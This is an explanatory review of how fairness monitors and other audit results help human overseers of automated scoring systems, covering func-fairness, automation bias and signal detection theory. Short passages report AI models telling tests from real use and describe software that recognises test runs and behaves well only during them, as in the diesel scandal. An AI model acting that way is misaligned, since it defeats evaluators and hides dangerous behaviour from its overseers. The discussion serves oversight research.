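# How software audit results can support human decisions about automated systems

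## Audit results, overseers and automation bias

Many organisations let software score people or cases and then ask an employee to approve or reject the result. The employee usually cannot see how the software produced that result. Automated tests can fill in some of the missing information by showing where a system fails or treats similar cases differently. Researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law have asked whether people decide better with this information, and what they are responsible for when they approve a result.

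*Software doping analysis for human oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the employee's position with an invented case. Unica works for a large university that uses software to score applicants to its computer science PhD programme. The software estimates how well each applicant would do from three facts: the ranking of their last university, their grade average and their result in a standardised test. Unica must reject everyone below a set threshold unless she finds something wrong with the score. There are 4,096 applicants, and for each one she can see the three facts and the score, but not how the software calculated the score from those facts.

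A program can help Unica by feeding made-up applicants into the scoring software and comparing their scores with those of the real ones. In the story, such a program, called a fairness monitor, flags three of the 4,096 applicants. One is Alexa, whose score is low enough for rejection. The monitor has found a counterexample, a constructed input that shows the system breaking the rule under test. The rule here is that similar people should get similar scores. The constructed applicant differs from Alexa only in his last university, ranked one place below hers, yet he scores above the threshold. Unica looks into the two universities and finds that most students at Alexa's are people of colour. She now has a reason to overrule the score and a suspicion about the whole system. The other two flagged applicants score far higher than their constructed counterparts. Unica reads their files, rejects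 one and lets the other through. All three flags indicate unequal treatment, but she has to decide for herself what to do about each.

The monitor gave her an audit result, which is what a structured test of a system found, whether about one output or the system as a whole. The word "audit" often implies more. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against a standard or a regulation. But *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of auditing practice, notes that what people call AI audits often lack independence. Auditors may also use evidence other than test results, and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists logs, documentation and development records. An audit result in the narrow sense may well come from the vendor's own engineers, so it is worth asking who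 ran the test.

Unica's monitor does black-box testing. The *black box testing* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes this as examining what an application does without looking into its internal workings. White-box access would add the model's parameters and intermediate computations. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often have only black-box access, while a company's own teams may see everything. Black-box testing can still prove that a system broke a rule by finding a counterexample. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the system follows the rule, because the search may have missed one.

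Unica is an overseer, a person assigned to check a system's outputs and able to change or stop them. The ability to act matters as much as the checking. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) does not count someone who only observes, or someone whose stop button does not work, as an overseer. When Unica lets a score stand, she gives her sign-off, a recorded approval that lets an output or a whole system take effect.

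### How results reach people

Unica receives a warning about one output while the case is still open. A report on the whole system, with error rates or average scores for different groups, is more useful to the engineers who maintain the scoring software. People who decide whether to release or keep using a system may get only a summary, often of tests they did not run and could not repeat.

These forms correspond fairly well to the three layers of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). Real-time oversight stops or changes single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight follows the system over many cases to retrain or redesign it. For example, a designer may watch for model drift, a change in a model's performance over time. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts.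 In the paper's example, a hospital compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

Gaube and colleagues also apply all three layers to one hiring system. The software transcribes recorded job interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor sound makes the transcripts worse, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and a bad transcript can lower the rating. The hiring manager has a warning tool that tracks transcription errors and sound quality, and the manager can ignore the rating and judge the applicant independently. A technician has a dashboard of benchmarks and fairness measures, which can show ratings shifting for one group of applicants, and the technician can stop the rating software. Compliance officers judge whether the problems the others report amount to unfairness, and they can also stop the software.

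The division of labour leaves gaps. If an applicant's recording is clear but the rating is unfair for some other reason, the manager's tool gives no warning, and only the technician's comparison of groups might expose the problem. When Gaube and colleagues wrote the roles down, they also found that two people formally in charge of oversight might each leave the problem to the other.

Results from one layer can also inform another. If Unica's monitor had flagged several hundred applicants instead of three, the individual warnings would together have amounted to a report on the system, and Biewer and colleagues think she should then make sure nobody uses the system until someone has explained the flags. The layers and forms match least well for release decisions, since Gaube and colleagues define oversight around systems in use, but audit results clearly shape those decisions too. The *International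 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking for oneself. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error that result. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, as Unica would if she missed an unfair score because no warning came up. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as Unica would if she overturned a sound score because of a mistaken flag.

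In Skitka's experiment, 80 undergraduates did a simulated flight task in which they had to keep an aircraft symbol on target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

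Over all 100 events, the students who had the aid made more correct responses than those who did not, about 89 compared with 84. The harm was concentrated in the few events where the aid failed, which are the ones an overseer is there to catch. Blind faith does not explain why the students followed the aid into error, since they estimated its reliability at about 81 per cent when it was really 94.

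Over-reliance and under-reliance are broader terms that describe the outcome, whatever its cause. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, as when Unica lets Alexa's rejection stand. Under-reliance means rejecting correct ones, as when Unica stops believing the software after a run of bad scores and overrules a sound one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of the US Military Academy with the general public, uses the term algorithm aversion for the reluctance to use algorithms. It also cites Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied, which suggests that better software may not solve the problem.

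Measuring automation bias takes some care because people also make mistakes unrelated to the aid. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, describes counting the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to wrong advice. This isolates the harm caused by the advice. It measures commission errors, but it misses cases the person never looked at, because they had no first judgement to change. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when the correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI.

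### Trusting the test too much

A test result is itself an automated output, so everything in the last few paragraphs applies to it. Unica's monitor can raise a false alarm, for instance by comparing an applicant with an invented one who could not plausibly exist. It can also miss unfair scores, because it stops searching after a set time. Biewer and colleagues warn that the tool's design must not suggest that the system has treated someone fairly just because the monitor found no counterexample. If Unica is pressed for time and begins to read only the flagged files, the other 4,093 applicants depend on how well the monitor searched.

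In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 software developers inspected programs in which the researchers had planted faults. They worked sometimes from scratch, sometimes from a review by ChatGPT, and sometimes from a review that was presented as automated and listed every planted fault. On average, they kept 89 per cent of ChatGPT's points. That alone doesn't show bias, since the points may have been good ones. A clearer sign is that developers who started from an automated review concentrated on the places it named, while those who started from scratch commented on widely varying parts of the code. Starting from ChatGPT's review increased the number of minor problems they found but not the number of serious ones, and it saved no time.

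A passed test may be more dangerous than a failed one because it gives the overseer a reason to stop checking. *The End of Code Review* (2026), an opinion paper, argues that people approve AI-written code because it looks correct, the tests pass and careful review takes too much effort. This explanation is plausible. The paper also recommends giving up human inspection, but that does not follow unless the alternative catches what humans miss.

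Experiments with AI models in the overseer's place provide some support for the asymmetry. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to audit code with the help of notes from an analysis tool, some of which had been falsified. False assurance that a safety check was present lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. A false alarm that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and the model often looked for the check and found it. The 19-point figure can't be assumed to apply to people, but the explanation might, since an alarm gives the overseer something specific to look for, unlike a reassurance.

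An audit result can also describe a test accurately but mislead people about how the system behaves in real use. For years European regulators tested diesel cars in a single, precisely defined procedure, and manufacturers wrote software that switched off the emission cleaning outside those conditions. Biewer and colleagues developed their method partly in response to that scandal. AI testing now has a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models more commonly distinguish tests from real use than they used to, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends test environments that the company under audit cannot observe or influence. A manager who approves a release based on a summary is more exposed to this problem than Unica, who can at least check the result against the applicant's file.

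### What the evidence has to settle

Biewer and colleagues want their monitor to help people make "better informed and more responsible decisions". Evidence that decisions are better informed is not necessarily evidence that they are more responsible, or vice versa.

The claim about information, that audit results improve decisions, holds only if overseers who receive them let fewer wrong outputs through without rejecting so many right ones that the gain disappears. The claim about responsibility is that audit results make the person who signs responsible in more than name. Biewer and colleagues reason that when the system is a black box, Unica cannot have well-founded beliefs about whether her approvals add to unfairness, so others cannot properly hold her responsible for it. With the monitor, she can form such beliefs and is no longer a mere "button-pusher". Their argument rests on this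 invented case, and they left user studies for later.

One claim could hold without the other. If Unica obeyed every flag without reading the file, good flags would improve her decisions, but she would not be using her own judgement. Or she might understand what was wrong with the system and have no authority to stop it. Gaube and colleagues warn of this second situation, in which an organisation gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm and so creates an illusion of human control.

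Theory can show when a warning could help, given how often the system and the warning are wrong, but it depends on assumptions about how people respond. Experiments test those assumptions. Skitka, Tufano and their colleagues planted the errors themselves, so they knew where they were, and could attribute differences between people with and without the aid to the aid itself. However, their participants had little at stake and worked on small, artificial tasks. Workplace records show how overseers handle warnings in their ordinary work over months or years, but they are weak on omission errors because a mistake that both the aid and the overseer missed usually leaves no entry. Case reports trace a single result from the test to the person who signed, and can establish what that person knew and had the power to stop. This makes them the most direct evidence on responsibility, but people tend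 to write them after something has gone wrong, so they cannot show how often careful overseers prevented harm.

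## Formal work: turning a fairness test into a warning about one case

Unica's fairness monitor grew out of a method for detecting rigged software in diesel cars. Biewer, Baum and colleagues described both uses in a 2023 preprint, followed by a journal version in 2024. Cars are the easier case because regulators had already defined normal inputs and how to measure the output.

### Robust cleanness

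Before a new car model could go on sale in the European Union, it had to pass an exhaust test on rollers in a laboratory. The driver followed a fixed speed profile, the New European Driving Cycle, for 1,180 seconds. Because every test used this profile, manufacturers could write software that recognised the test and cleaned the exhaust properly only while it was running. Over more than ten years, they sold millions of cars with such software. Biewer and colleagues use the term "software doping" for cases where a product's maker hides a function in its software that works against the interests of the user or of society.

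A regulator who tests one known input learns little about how the software handles others. Robust cleanness, a definition from earlier research on doping, extends the requirement to everything near that input. The parties agree on a contract that lists the standard inputs, defines how to measure the distance between two inputs and between two outputs, and sets a limit for each distance. The software is robustly clean if every input within the input limit of a standard input produces an output within the output limit of the output for that standard input. The definition places no requirement on inputs beyond the input limit. Doped software could still pass by recognising all the inputs near the test, but it would then have to clean the exhaust over a much wider range of driving.

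For the cars, the input is the speed at each second and the output is the amount of nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. Biewer and colleagues let the speed differ by up to 15 km/h from the official profile and studied two Audi A6 diesels, one approved in 2020 and its successor from 2021. Their search needed hundreds of test drives, too many to do by hand, so they recorded a few trips on public roads and used the recordings to predict the emissions for any speed profile. For the 2020 car, they predicted 86 milligrams per kilometre on the official profile and allowed a difference of 88. The search found a nearby profile with predicted emissions of 182 milligrams, a difference of 96, which breaks the contract. For the 2021 car, the prediction was 9 and the allowed difference 40, and the worst profile in 100 searches reached 11.

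Nobody drove the offending profile in the real car, so the result for the 2020 model is a lead for further testing, not yet proof. Software that scores applicants is easier to test in this respect, because a computer can run it on any input and record the actual output.

### From cars to people

There is no official standard applicant, so the idea needs some changes before it fits people. The starting point is individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues put it into mathematical form in *Fairness through awareness* (2012). They assume that someone can measure how far apart two people are and how far apart two outputs are. A system is then fair if there is a constant L such that, for every pair of possible inputs,

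output distance ≤ L × input distance.

This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how steeply a function can rise or fall. With L = 3, two applicants who are 2 apart can get scores that differ by at most 6.

Biewer and colleagues think this definition, which they call Lipschitz fairness, has three limits in practice. The first is that a single constant can be too crude. In their example, an imaginary hiring program combines five marks, each between 0 and 1, into an overall score. An applicant with a skill mark of 0.20 scores 0.53, and an otherwise identical applicant with a skill mark of 0.19 scores 0.50. The job requires a minimum of skill, so they regard this small step as reasonable. To permit it, L must be at least 6.7. They then alter the program so that skill marks of 0.20 and 0.13 give overall scores of 0.67 and 0.49. They consider this larger step unfair, but L = 6.7 allows a difference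 of up to 0.21 here, so the program passes. L limits only steepness, and the larger step is no steeper than the small one, so no value of L can permit the small step and rule out the larger one.

The definition also covers every pair of possible inputs, including pairs in which neither person exists. Unfairness between two imaginary applicants is at most a threat of future harm. Finally, even to check that one real applicant was treated fairly, a program could have to compare her with every possible input, and Unica needs an answer while the case is open.

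The authors' replacement is func-fairness. It puts a freely chosen function f in the place of the constant, and it requires one person in each comparison to be a real applicant. A system is func-fair for a set of applicants if, for every applicant in the set and every possible input,

output distance ≤ f(input distance).

The two distance measures and f together form the fairness contract. If f(x) = L × x and the set of applicants contains every possible input, func-fairness is the same as Lipschitz fairness.

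For the hiring program, the paper uses an f that is steep at short distances and flatter at long ones. It allows a difference of about 0.037 for the small step of 0.03 and about 0.126 for the large step of 0.18, so func-fairness accepts the original program and rejects the altered one. However, f consists of three separate pieces, and the limit drops from 0.081 to 0.041 where the first piece ends, at an input distance of 0.01. The limit is therefore stricter for two applicants slightly more than 0.01 apart than for two slightly less than 0.01 apart. The paper presents the function only as an illustration, and the defect is easy to repair. If the pieces joined into one rising line, the limit for the large step would be about 0.166, still below 0.18, so the altered program would still be rejected.

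The second person in each comparison can be invented, so the test does not depend on who else applied. *Taming the AI Monster*, a shorter account from 2024 by Baum, Biewer and colleagues, explains why this matters. If Unica compared Alexa with just the other 4,095 applicants, it could discover that the software had treated her unfairly only if someone with exactly the right grade, test result and university happened to apply in the same year.

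### The fairness score

The monitor needs more than a yes or no, because it has to know whether it is getting closer to a violation. It therefore calculates a fairness score for each pair of a real and a constructed applicant:

fairness score = f(input distance) − output distance.

A negative score means that the two outputs are further apart than the contract allows.

Suppose the software gives scores from 0 to 100, f(x) = 5 + 2x, and the input distance between a real applicant and a constructed one is 1. The limit is then 5 + 2 = 7. If the real applicant scores 38 and the constructed one scores 66, the output distance is 28 and the fairness score is 7 − 28 = −21. If their scores were only 3.5 apart, the fairness score would be 7 − 3.5 = 3.5.

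A score of −21 is hard to interpret without knowing the limit, so the monitor divides the score by the limit before showing the result to the overseer. The normalised scores in the example are −21/7 = −3 and 3.5/7 = 0.5. A normalised score of 1 means the outputs are identical, and 0 means they are as far apart as the contract permits. Below zero, a score of −n means the gap is n + 1 times the limit, so −3 means a gap of four times the limit.

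The monitor finds the lowest score before division and normalises only that one, so it can miss a pair with a lower normalised score. Suppose that it also tries a constructed applicant at a distance of 10, where the limit is 25, and finds an output gap of 50. The score is −25, which is lower than −21, so the monitor reports this pair with a normalised score of −1. Unica would then see a gap of twice the limit, although the monitor had already found one of four times the limit between two much more similar people. If she sorted her flags by normalised score, she could rank this case too low.

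### How the monitor searches

There are usually too many possible inputs to try one by one, so the monitor samples them with a method that engineers use to look for failures in cars and other machines. It works as follows for one real applicant.

1. It starts with a copy of the real applicant. The two have the same score, so the fairness score is simply f(0), or 5 in the example above.
2. It proposes a new constructed applicant on the basis of the current one.
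3. It runs the scoring software on the new applicant and calculates the fairness score against the real one.
4. If the fairness score is lower than the current one, it moves to the new applicant. If the score is higher, it sometimes moves anyway, with a probability of exp(−β × increase), where β is a setting that the operator can adjust.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the time is up, and keeps a separate record of the lowest score so far.

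The monitor sometimes moves to a constructed applicant who reveals less unfairness, because a search that only ever lowered the fairness score could get stuck and miss worse cases. For example, a small change in the grade and a small change in the test result might each raise the score, while both together would expose a large gap. With β = 0.5, the monitor accepts a move from a score of 2 to a score of 4 with a probability of exp(−1), or about 0.37. It accepts a move from 2 to 10 with a probability of only about 0.02. The record in step 5 keeps the worst case found so far, even when the search moves away from it.

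When the time is up, the overseer gets the software's output for the real applicant, the normalised fairness score, and the constructed applicant with the output for that applicant. The last item lets Unica investigate the warning. With only a score of −3, she would know that something was wrong but not where to look.

The monitor doesn't need access to the scoring software's internals, but it does need permission to run the software very often. At an illustrative 1,000 proposals per applicant, Unica's 4,096 applicants would require about 4 million extra runs. Long bursts of slightly altered applicants also look quite different from ordinary use, so a vendor who wanted to deceive the university could in principle write software to recognise the test runs and score fairly during them, as in the diesel case. An operator would have to disguise the test runs to prevent this.

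### Unica's three flags

In the paper's hypothetical example, the monitor gives negative scores to three of the 4,096 applicants, Alexa, John and Eugene. In Alexa's case, described earlier, the monitor supplies the comparison but has no information about race. Unica suspects racial discrimination behind the odd jump in the scores only after researching the two universities.

John got an average score, enough to stay in the running, while his counterpart scored much lower. Unica opens John's file and finds a degree from a notorious online university, a grade point average of 1.8 and a test result of 13 per cent. She concludes that the software overrated him and rejects him. Eugene got a top score and his counterpart only an average one. Unica suspects that Eugene's score is also too high, but an average score would still have kept him in the running, so she leaves the decision unchanged.

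A negative score shows that two outputs are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Alexa's score looked too low compared with her counterpart's, while John's looked too high. Unica had to use the files and her own knowledge of universities to decide which output was wrong in each case, and she helped one applicant and rejected another after the same kind of flag.

John's rejection is a less clear success than the paper suggests. The monitor exposed a fault that would have favoured him unfairly, but Unica read his file only because of the flag. If other weak applicants also scored above the threshold but had no counterpart with a very different score, nobody looked at their files and they stayed in. A fault that overrated all weak applicants equally would produce no flags, because the monitor only compares the software's scores with one another and has no independent information about who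 would do well in a PhD programme.

This follows from how the paper defines the monitor's job. The paper defines discrimination as treating similar cases differently, or different cases alike, without a justifying reason. The monitor checks only whether similar cases are treated differently, and it cannot assess whether a reason justifies the difference. It also doesn't cover unfairness that arises outside the software, for instance when the data describe someone badly or the person who decides is prejudiced.

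### What a score proves

If the monitor reports a negative score, the system has broken the contract. Func-fairness requires the limit to hold for every possible input, so one pair that exceeds it refutes the claim. The monitor gets that pair's outputs by running the software on both inputs, not by estimating them, and anyone with access can repeat the two runs and do the subtraction.

A positive score does not prove that the system treats the person fairly, because the search may have missed a pair with a negative score. The lowest score found is only an upper limit on the lowest score that exists, so Biewer and colleagues claim too much when they write that even an unsuccessful search reveals how robustly the system treats people fairly. If the monitor reports 0.5 for an applicant, the true worst case may be 0.4 or −3, and nobody can tell from the reported score which is more likely. A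 longer search makes a miss less probable, but the paper gives no formula for how much less.

Unica might be able to avoid this problem because its system is so simple. Suppose the ranking lists 500 universities, there are 31 possible grade averages and the test has 101 possible results. The software could then receive only about 1.6 million different inputs. The university could run it on all of them once, store the scores and compare every applicant with the complete table. A clean result would then prove that the system had kept to the contract for that applicant. The random search is more useful for systems with dozens of inputs, where a complete table would be too large to compute, but a reassuring score also deserves the least trust in those systems.

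### Choosing the contract

Even a proven violation shows only that the system broke the contract. If the invented example had used f(x) = 30 + 2x instead of 5 + 2x, the limit would have been 32, and the gap of 28 would not have been a violation. The result depends just as much on how input distance is measured. Someone has to decide how many places in a university ranking equal one step in the grade average, and experiments alone cannot settle that.

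Biewer and colleagues offer no default contract. They call the choice of suitable measures an open question that several disciplines will have to answer together. They say developers have a duty to ensure that adequate measures are found, as do the public authorities, supervisory bodies and certifiers who can enforce the choice. They add that the contract should not depend on the particular people under review, since the monitor could otherwise introduce unfairness of its own. A vendor free to choose the contract would have a reason to pick a lenient one, and the overseer would then see few flags and might take this as a sign that the system is fair.

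The monitor can miss a disadvantage to a whole group even when the measure of difference between applicants seems perfectly reasonable. Suppose that universities with many students of colour tend to rank lower, and that the software takes away a few points for every ten places. Applicants from neighbouring universities in the ranking then get nearly the same score. Applicants from universities far apart in the ranking get very different scores, but the contract allows this because the applicants also differ greatly by this measure, so the monitor would give no warning. It caught Alexa's case because the scores jumped between two neighbouring universities, and it's much better at finding such jumps than at finding a steady slope across the ranking.

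False alarms occur because func-fairness compares each applicant with every possible input, including many that describe no real person. The monitor might construct an applicant with a perfect grade average from the top-ranked university and a test result of zero. If the software gives this invented applicant a strange score, the monitor may flag a real applicant because of it. The software has then broken the contract, but the flag is no reason to doubt the real applicant's score.

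This is deliberate. The method is designed to compare applicants with too many possible people rather than too few, on the assumption that a competent overseer will recognise an implausible counterpart in most cases. That may be right when an applicant is described by three facts, but it is less obvious when there are fifty. The monitor also returns only the constructed applicant with the lowest fairness score. If that one is absurd, Unica will dismiss the flag and never learn about a plausible counterpart with a slightly higher score. A list of the worst five or ten would reduce this risk but require more reading.

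Applicants could also exploit the results. A constructed counterpart with a better score shows an applicant how to get a better score, so the paper suggests limiting who can see it. The danger is greatest where applicants write the input themselves, as in a CV, and smaller where a university confirms the grades. However, withholding the results can make discrimination harder to prove. As the paper's legal appendix explains, a person who claims discrimination under European law normally has to present facts that support the claim, which is extremely difficult against a complex algorithm. The paper suggests that monitoring results could provide this initial evidence and shift the burden of proof to the other side, but Alexa cannot use results that the university keeps from her. One compromise would be to release the results only after the decision, although a later applicant could still learn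 from them.

### When outputs vary from run to run

So far the scoring software has always given the same applicant the same score. Many systems do not, including those built on language models, which often choose their words partly at random. The proof of a breach does not work for these systems. Suppose that a system sometimes gives an applicant 50 points and sometimes 60, and that the contract allows the scores of identical applicants to differ by 5. The monitor first compares the applicant with her own copy. If she gets 50 in one run and the copy gets 60 in the next, the fairness score is 5 − 10 = −5, and the monitor flags her even though she was compared only with herself.

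The general theory behind the monitor does cover such systems. It takes into account all the outputs the system could give for an input and divides the requirement into two parts. Under the lower requirement, every output possible for the standard input must have a close match among those possible for the nearby input, so that the system loses none of its behaviour. The upper requirement is the reverse: every output possible for the nearby input must have a close match among those for the standard input, so that no new behaviour appears. The two requirements are equivalent when every input has exactly one output, which is why the fairness monitor can ignore the distinction.

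For people, even both requirements together would be too weak, because they consider only which outputs are possible and not how often each occurs. If Alexa got 60 points in one run out of a hundred and her counterpart got 60 in ninety-nine, the same two scores would be possible for both and the system would pass. A fair comparison would need many runs for each person and a measure of how much the two distributions of scores differ. The report to the overseer would then contain a statistical estimate instead of a single pair of scores.

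### Monitoring groups instead of individuals

Other monitors work with statistical estimates from the start, because they compare groups. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that watches a stream of decisions, such as a bank's responses to loan applications from groups A and B. It can track measures such as demographic parity, the difference between the two groups' chances of getting a loan. After each decision, the monitor updates its estimate and gives a range that contains the true difference with a chosen level of confidence.

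In the simplest version, where the monitor can see everything it needs, the margin on either side of the estimate is

√(σ² / 2t × ln(2/δ)).

Here σ is the width of the range of the measure's possible values, t is the number of observations and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. A difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so σ = 2, and each observation is a pair of applicants, one from each group. At 95 per cent confidence, 100 pairs give a margin of about 27 percentage points, and reducing it to 2.7 points takes 10,000 pairs.

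Suppose that 200 of Unica's applicants came from universities like Alexa's. The smaller group limits the number of pairs, so the margin would be about 19 percentage points. If the software rejected these applicants 10 points more often than the others, the monitor could not rule out chance as the cause. The individual monitor, by contrast, can prove a breach in Alexa's case from two runs of the software, before anyone has looked at the second applicant.

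Henzinger and colleagues offer two kinds of guarantee, and the right one depends on how the overseer uses the monitor. The pointwise guarantee holds at any single moment chosen in advance, which is enough for someone who reads the result once at the end of the year. An overseer who checks after every decision and acts as soon as the range excludes zero has thousands of opportunities to be misled by chance, so she needs the uniform guarantee, which covers all moments at once but gives wider ranges. Both guarantees assume that the bank's rule for granting loans stays the same. If a software update changes the rule, decisions made under the old one would distort the estimate for the new one.

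*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) tests a similar approach on simulated hiring. The operator chooses the confidence level and the size of difference that should raise an alarm. The monitor could distinguish a fair system from an unfair one after a reasonably small number of decisions, though the researchers had built the unfairness into the simulation themselves. Practitioners still worry about small numbers. For *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), He, Baranowska and colleagues worked with a European job platform that has more than 10 million candidates. The platform's team wanted the monitor to recommend a minimum number of candidates per job offer or group and to indicate how reliable each result was.

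Neither type of monitor can replace the other. A bank could grant loans to both groups at the same rate and still treat individual applicants arbitrarily. A system could also pass every individual comparison and still reject one group far more often, as in the example of the steady slope down the university ranking. The two monitors' results are also useful to different people. Gaube and colleagues treat group monitoring as part of longer-term oversight. An estimate for a whole group gives Unica no reason to overrule Alexa's score in particular.

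Another drawback of group monitoring is that somebody must know who belongs to which group. European data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnicity, so He and colleagues had to design a procedure in which candidates give it to an independent third party after receiving their results. Biewer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by having the university log individual scores and check later whether members of some groups receive negative scores more often. Whoever analysed the log would need the sensitive information, but the scoring software and the overseer would not. Such an analysis would not settle a legal dispute. He and colleagues point out that a court may find discrimination in a system that looks fair on a given measure, and may also accept a disadvantage that is objectively justified.

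### The missing user study

The paper offers only predictions about whether the monitor helps an overseer. It predicts that the flags will improve situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. It also predicts that Unica will become better at judging when to rely on the scoring software, and that with some experience she might even learn to foresee where it will go wrong.

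They planned studies in which people would make hiring decisions with and without the monitor, but they reported no results, and none seem to have appeared since. They describe their application as a toy example and say that the monitor still needs a suitable interface for people who are not computer scientists. Others have kept working on checks of single decisions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for example, presents a tool that runs alongside the software companies use to manage job applications.

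The lack of a user study matters most for the inventors' decision to tolerate false alarms. They let the monitor compare applicants with implausible people because they trust the overseer to notice when a comparison is implausible. Overseers who don't notice may overturn sound scores, and those who see too many such comparisons may stop reading the flags. Two of the inventors, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, also worked on the oversight framework of Gaube and colleagues, who concede that the conditions for effective human oversight are "yet to be understood".

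## Theory: when a warning helps an overseer find errors

Until someone tests the fairness monitor with real overseers, signal detection theory is the best guide to whether it would help them. The theory, which dates from the 1940s, deals with how people decide whether a faint signal is present in noise, such as a quiet tone in a hiss. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to oversight. They treat a wrong output, whether inaccurate or unfair, as the signal and a sound output as noise, and argue that oversight works only if people detect wrong outputs reliably.

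### Hits, misses and false alarms

If someone objects to a wrong output, that is a hit, and if they let it through, that is a miss. Objecting to a sound output is a false alarm, and letting it through is a correct rejection. The same terms apply to a monitor, where a flag counts as an objection.

Take an invented example in which a system produces 1,000 outputs and 20 of them are wrong. A monitor checks them all, with these results:

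| | Wrong outputs | Sound outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The hit rate H is 16/20, or 80 per cent, and the false-alarm rate F is 49/980, or 5 per cent.

The theory assumes that every output gives the checker some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Wrong outputs usually give more evidence than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves side by side. The checker objects whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Two quantities describe the checker's performance:

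d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so Z(0.80) is 0.84 and Z(0.05) is −1.64. The monitor therefore has a d' of about 2.5 and a c of about 0.4.

Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves. When d' is zero, the checker cannot tell wrong outputs from sound ones. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold. When c is zero, the threshold lies halfway between the curves, and a positive c means the checker requires more evidence before objecting.

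Accuracy alone is a poor substitute for these two numbers. The monitor classifies 947 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, but a monitor that never flagged anything would classify 980 correctly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also points out that a change in an overseer's accuracy doesn't show whether she has become better at seeing errors or just more suspicious.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 participants to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, and others had recommendations from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity (the ability to tell sets with the theme from sets without it) differed significantly between the groups. However, participants who received the AI's recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence, with a decision threshold (c) lower by 0.19 to 0.34.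 Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, which goes a little far because their participants were laypeople.

### Why unfairness is harder to detect

Langer and colleagues expect features of the task, the system and the person to affect both quantities. In the more detailed framework of Gaube and colleagues, an overseer overlooks warning signs if the interface presents them badly, if she has too little time or training, or if her attention lapses. These factors mainly lower sensitivity. Her beliefs about the system, and how bad she thinks the consequences of an error or an intervention would be, mainly affect how much evidence she wants before she acts.

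Unfairness is harder to detect than a factual error because someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Unica can check a grade in Alexa's file against a certificate, but whether Alexa's score is unfair depends on which other applicants count as similar to her. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) name further obstacles in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*. Observers often cannot see how the same decision-maker treats comparable people. Group membership tends to go together with other differences that might explain the outcome, and people who discriminate often hide it.

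Jakob and colleagues ran five studies of how people detect gender discrimination. In most of them, participants learned a rule for who deserved a pay rise, then looked at a company's decisions and flagged those they suspected of bias. Participants suspected discrimination more readily when a decision fitted common expectations about who suffers from it, which reflected a change in response bias. They also suspected it more readily when a decision harmed the employee, and this harm had a large effect on response bias but a small one on sensitivity.

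If Unica reacts the same way, she will suspect unfairness in Alexa's low score sooner than in Eugene's inflated one, even when the evidence is equally strong. The fairness monitor applies the same limit to both scores. It also constructs a comparable person, which observers usually lack, so there is good reason to expect it to raise her sensitivity as well as her suspicion.

### Reading only the flagged files

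In the invented example, about a quarter of the 65 flags are correct. An overseer who reads only the flagged files skips the other 935 but can find at most 16 of the 20 errors.

Suppose a weak overseer would find 10 errors if she read all 1,000 files without help. The monitor could raise her total to 16. A strong overseer who would find 18 on her own would find at least two fewer with the monitor.

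Even the weak overseer's gain is uncertain, because she still has to recognise the error when she opens a flagged file. If she continues to recognise only half the errors she reads, she will find 8 of the 16, which is fewer than before. She must recognise at least 11 to do better than before. That seems achievable, since she could spend about 15 times as long on each file, and a good counterexample would show her where to look.

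Reading fewer files also gives her fewer chances to overrule sound outputs. If an overseer wrongly overrules 5 per cent of the sound outputs she reads, she makes 49 such mistakes in the full set and only two or three among the flagged files. The number among the flagged files would probably be higher, because sound outputs that confuse the monitor may confuse her too. Still, the strong overseer might accept missing a few more errors in return for making far fewer wrong objections. Whether that is the better choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

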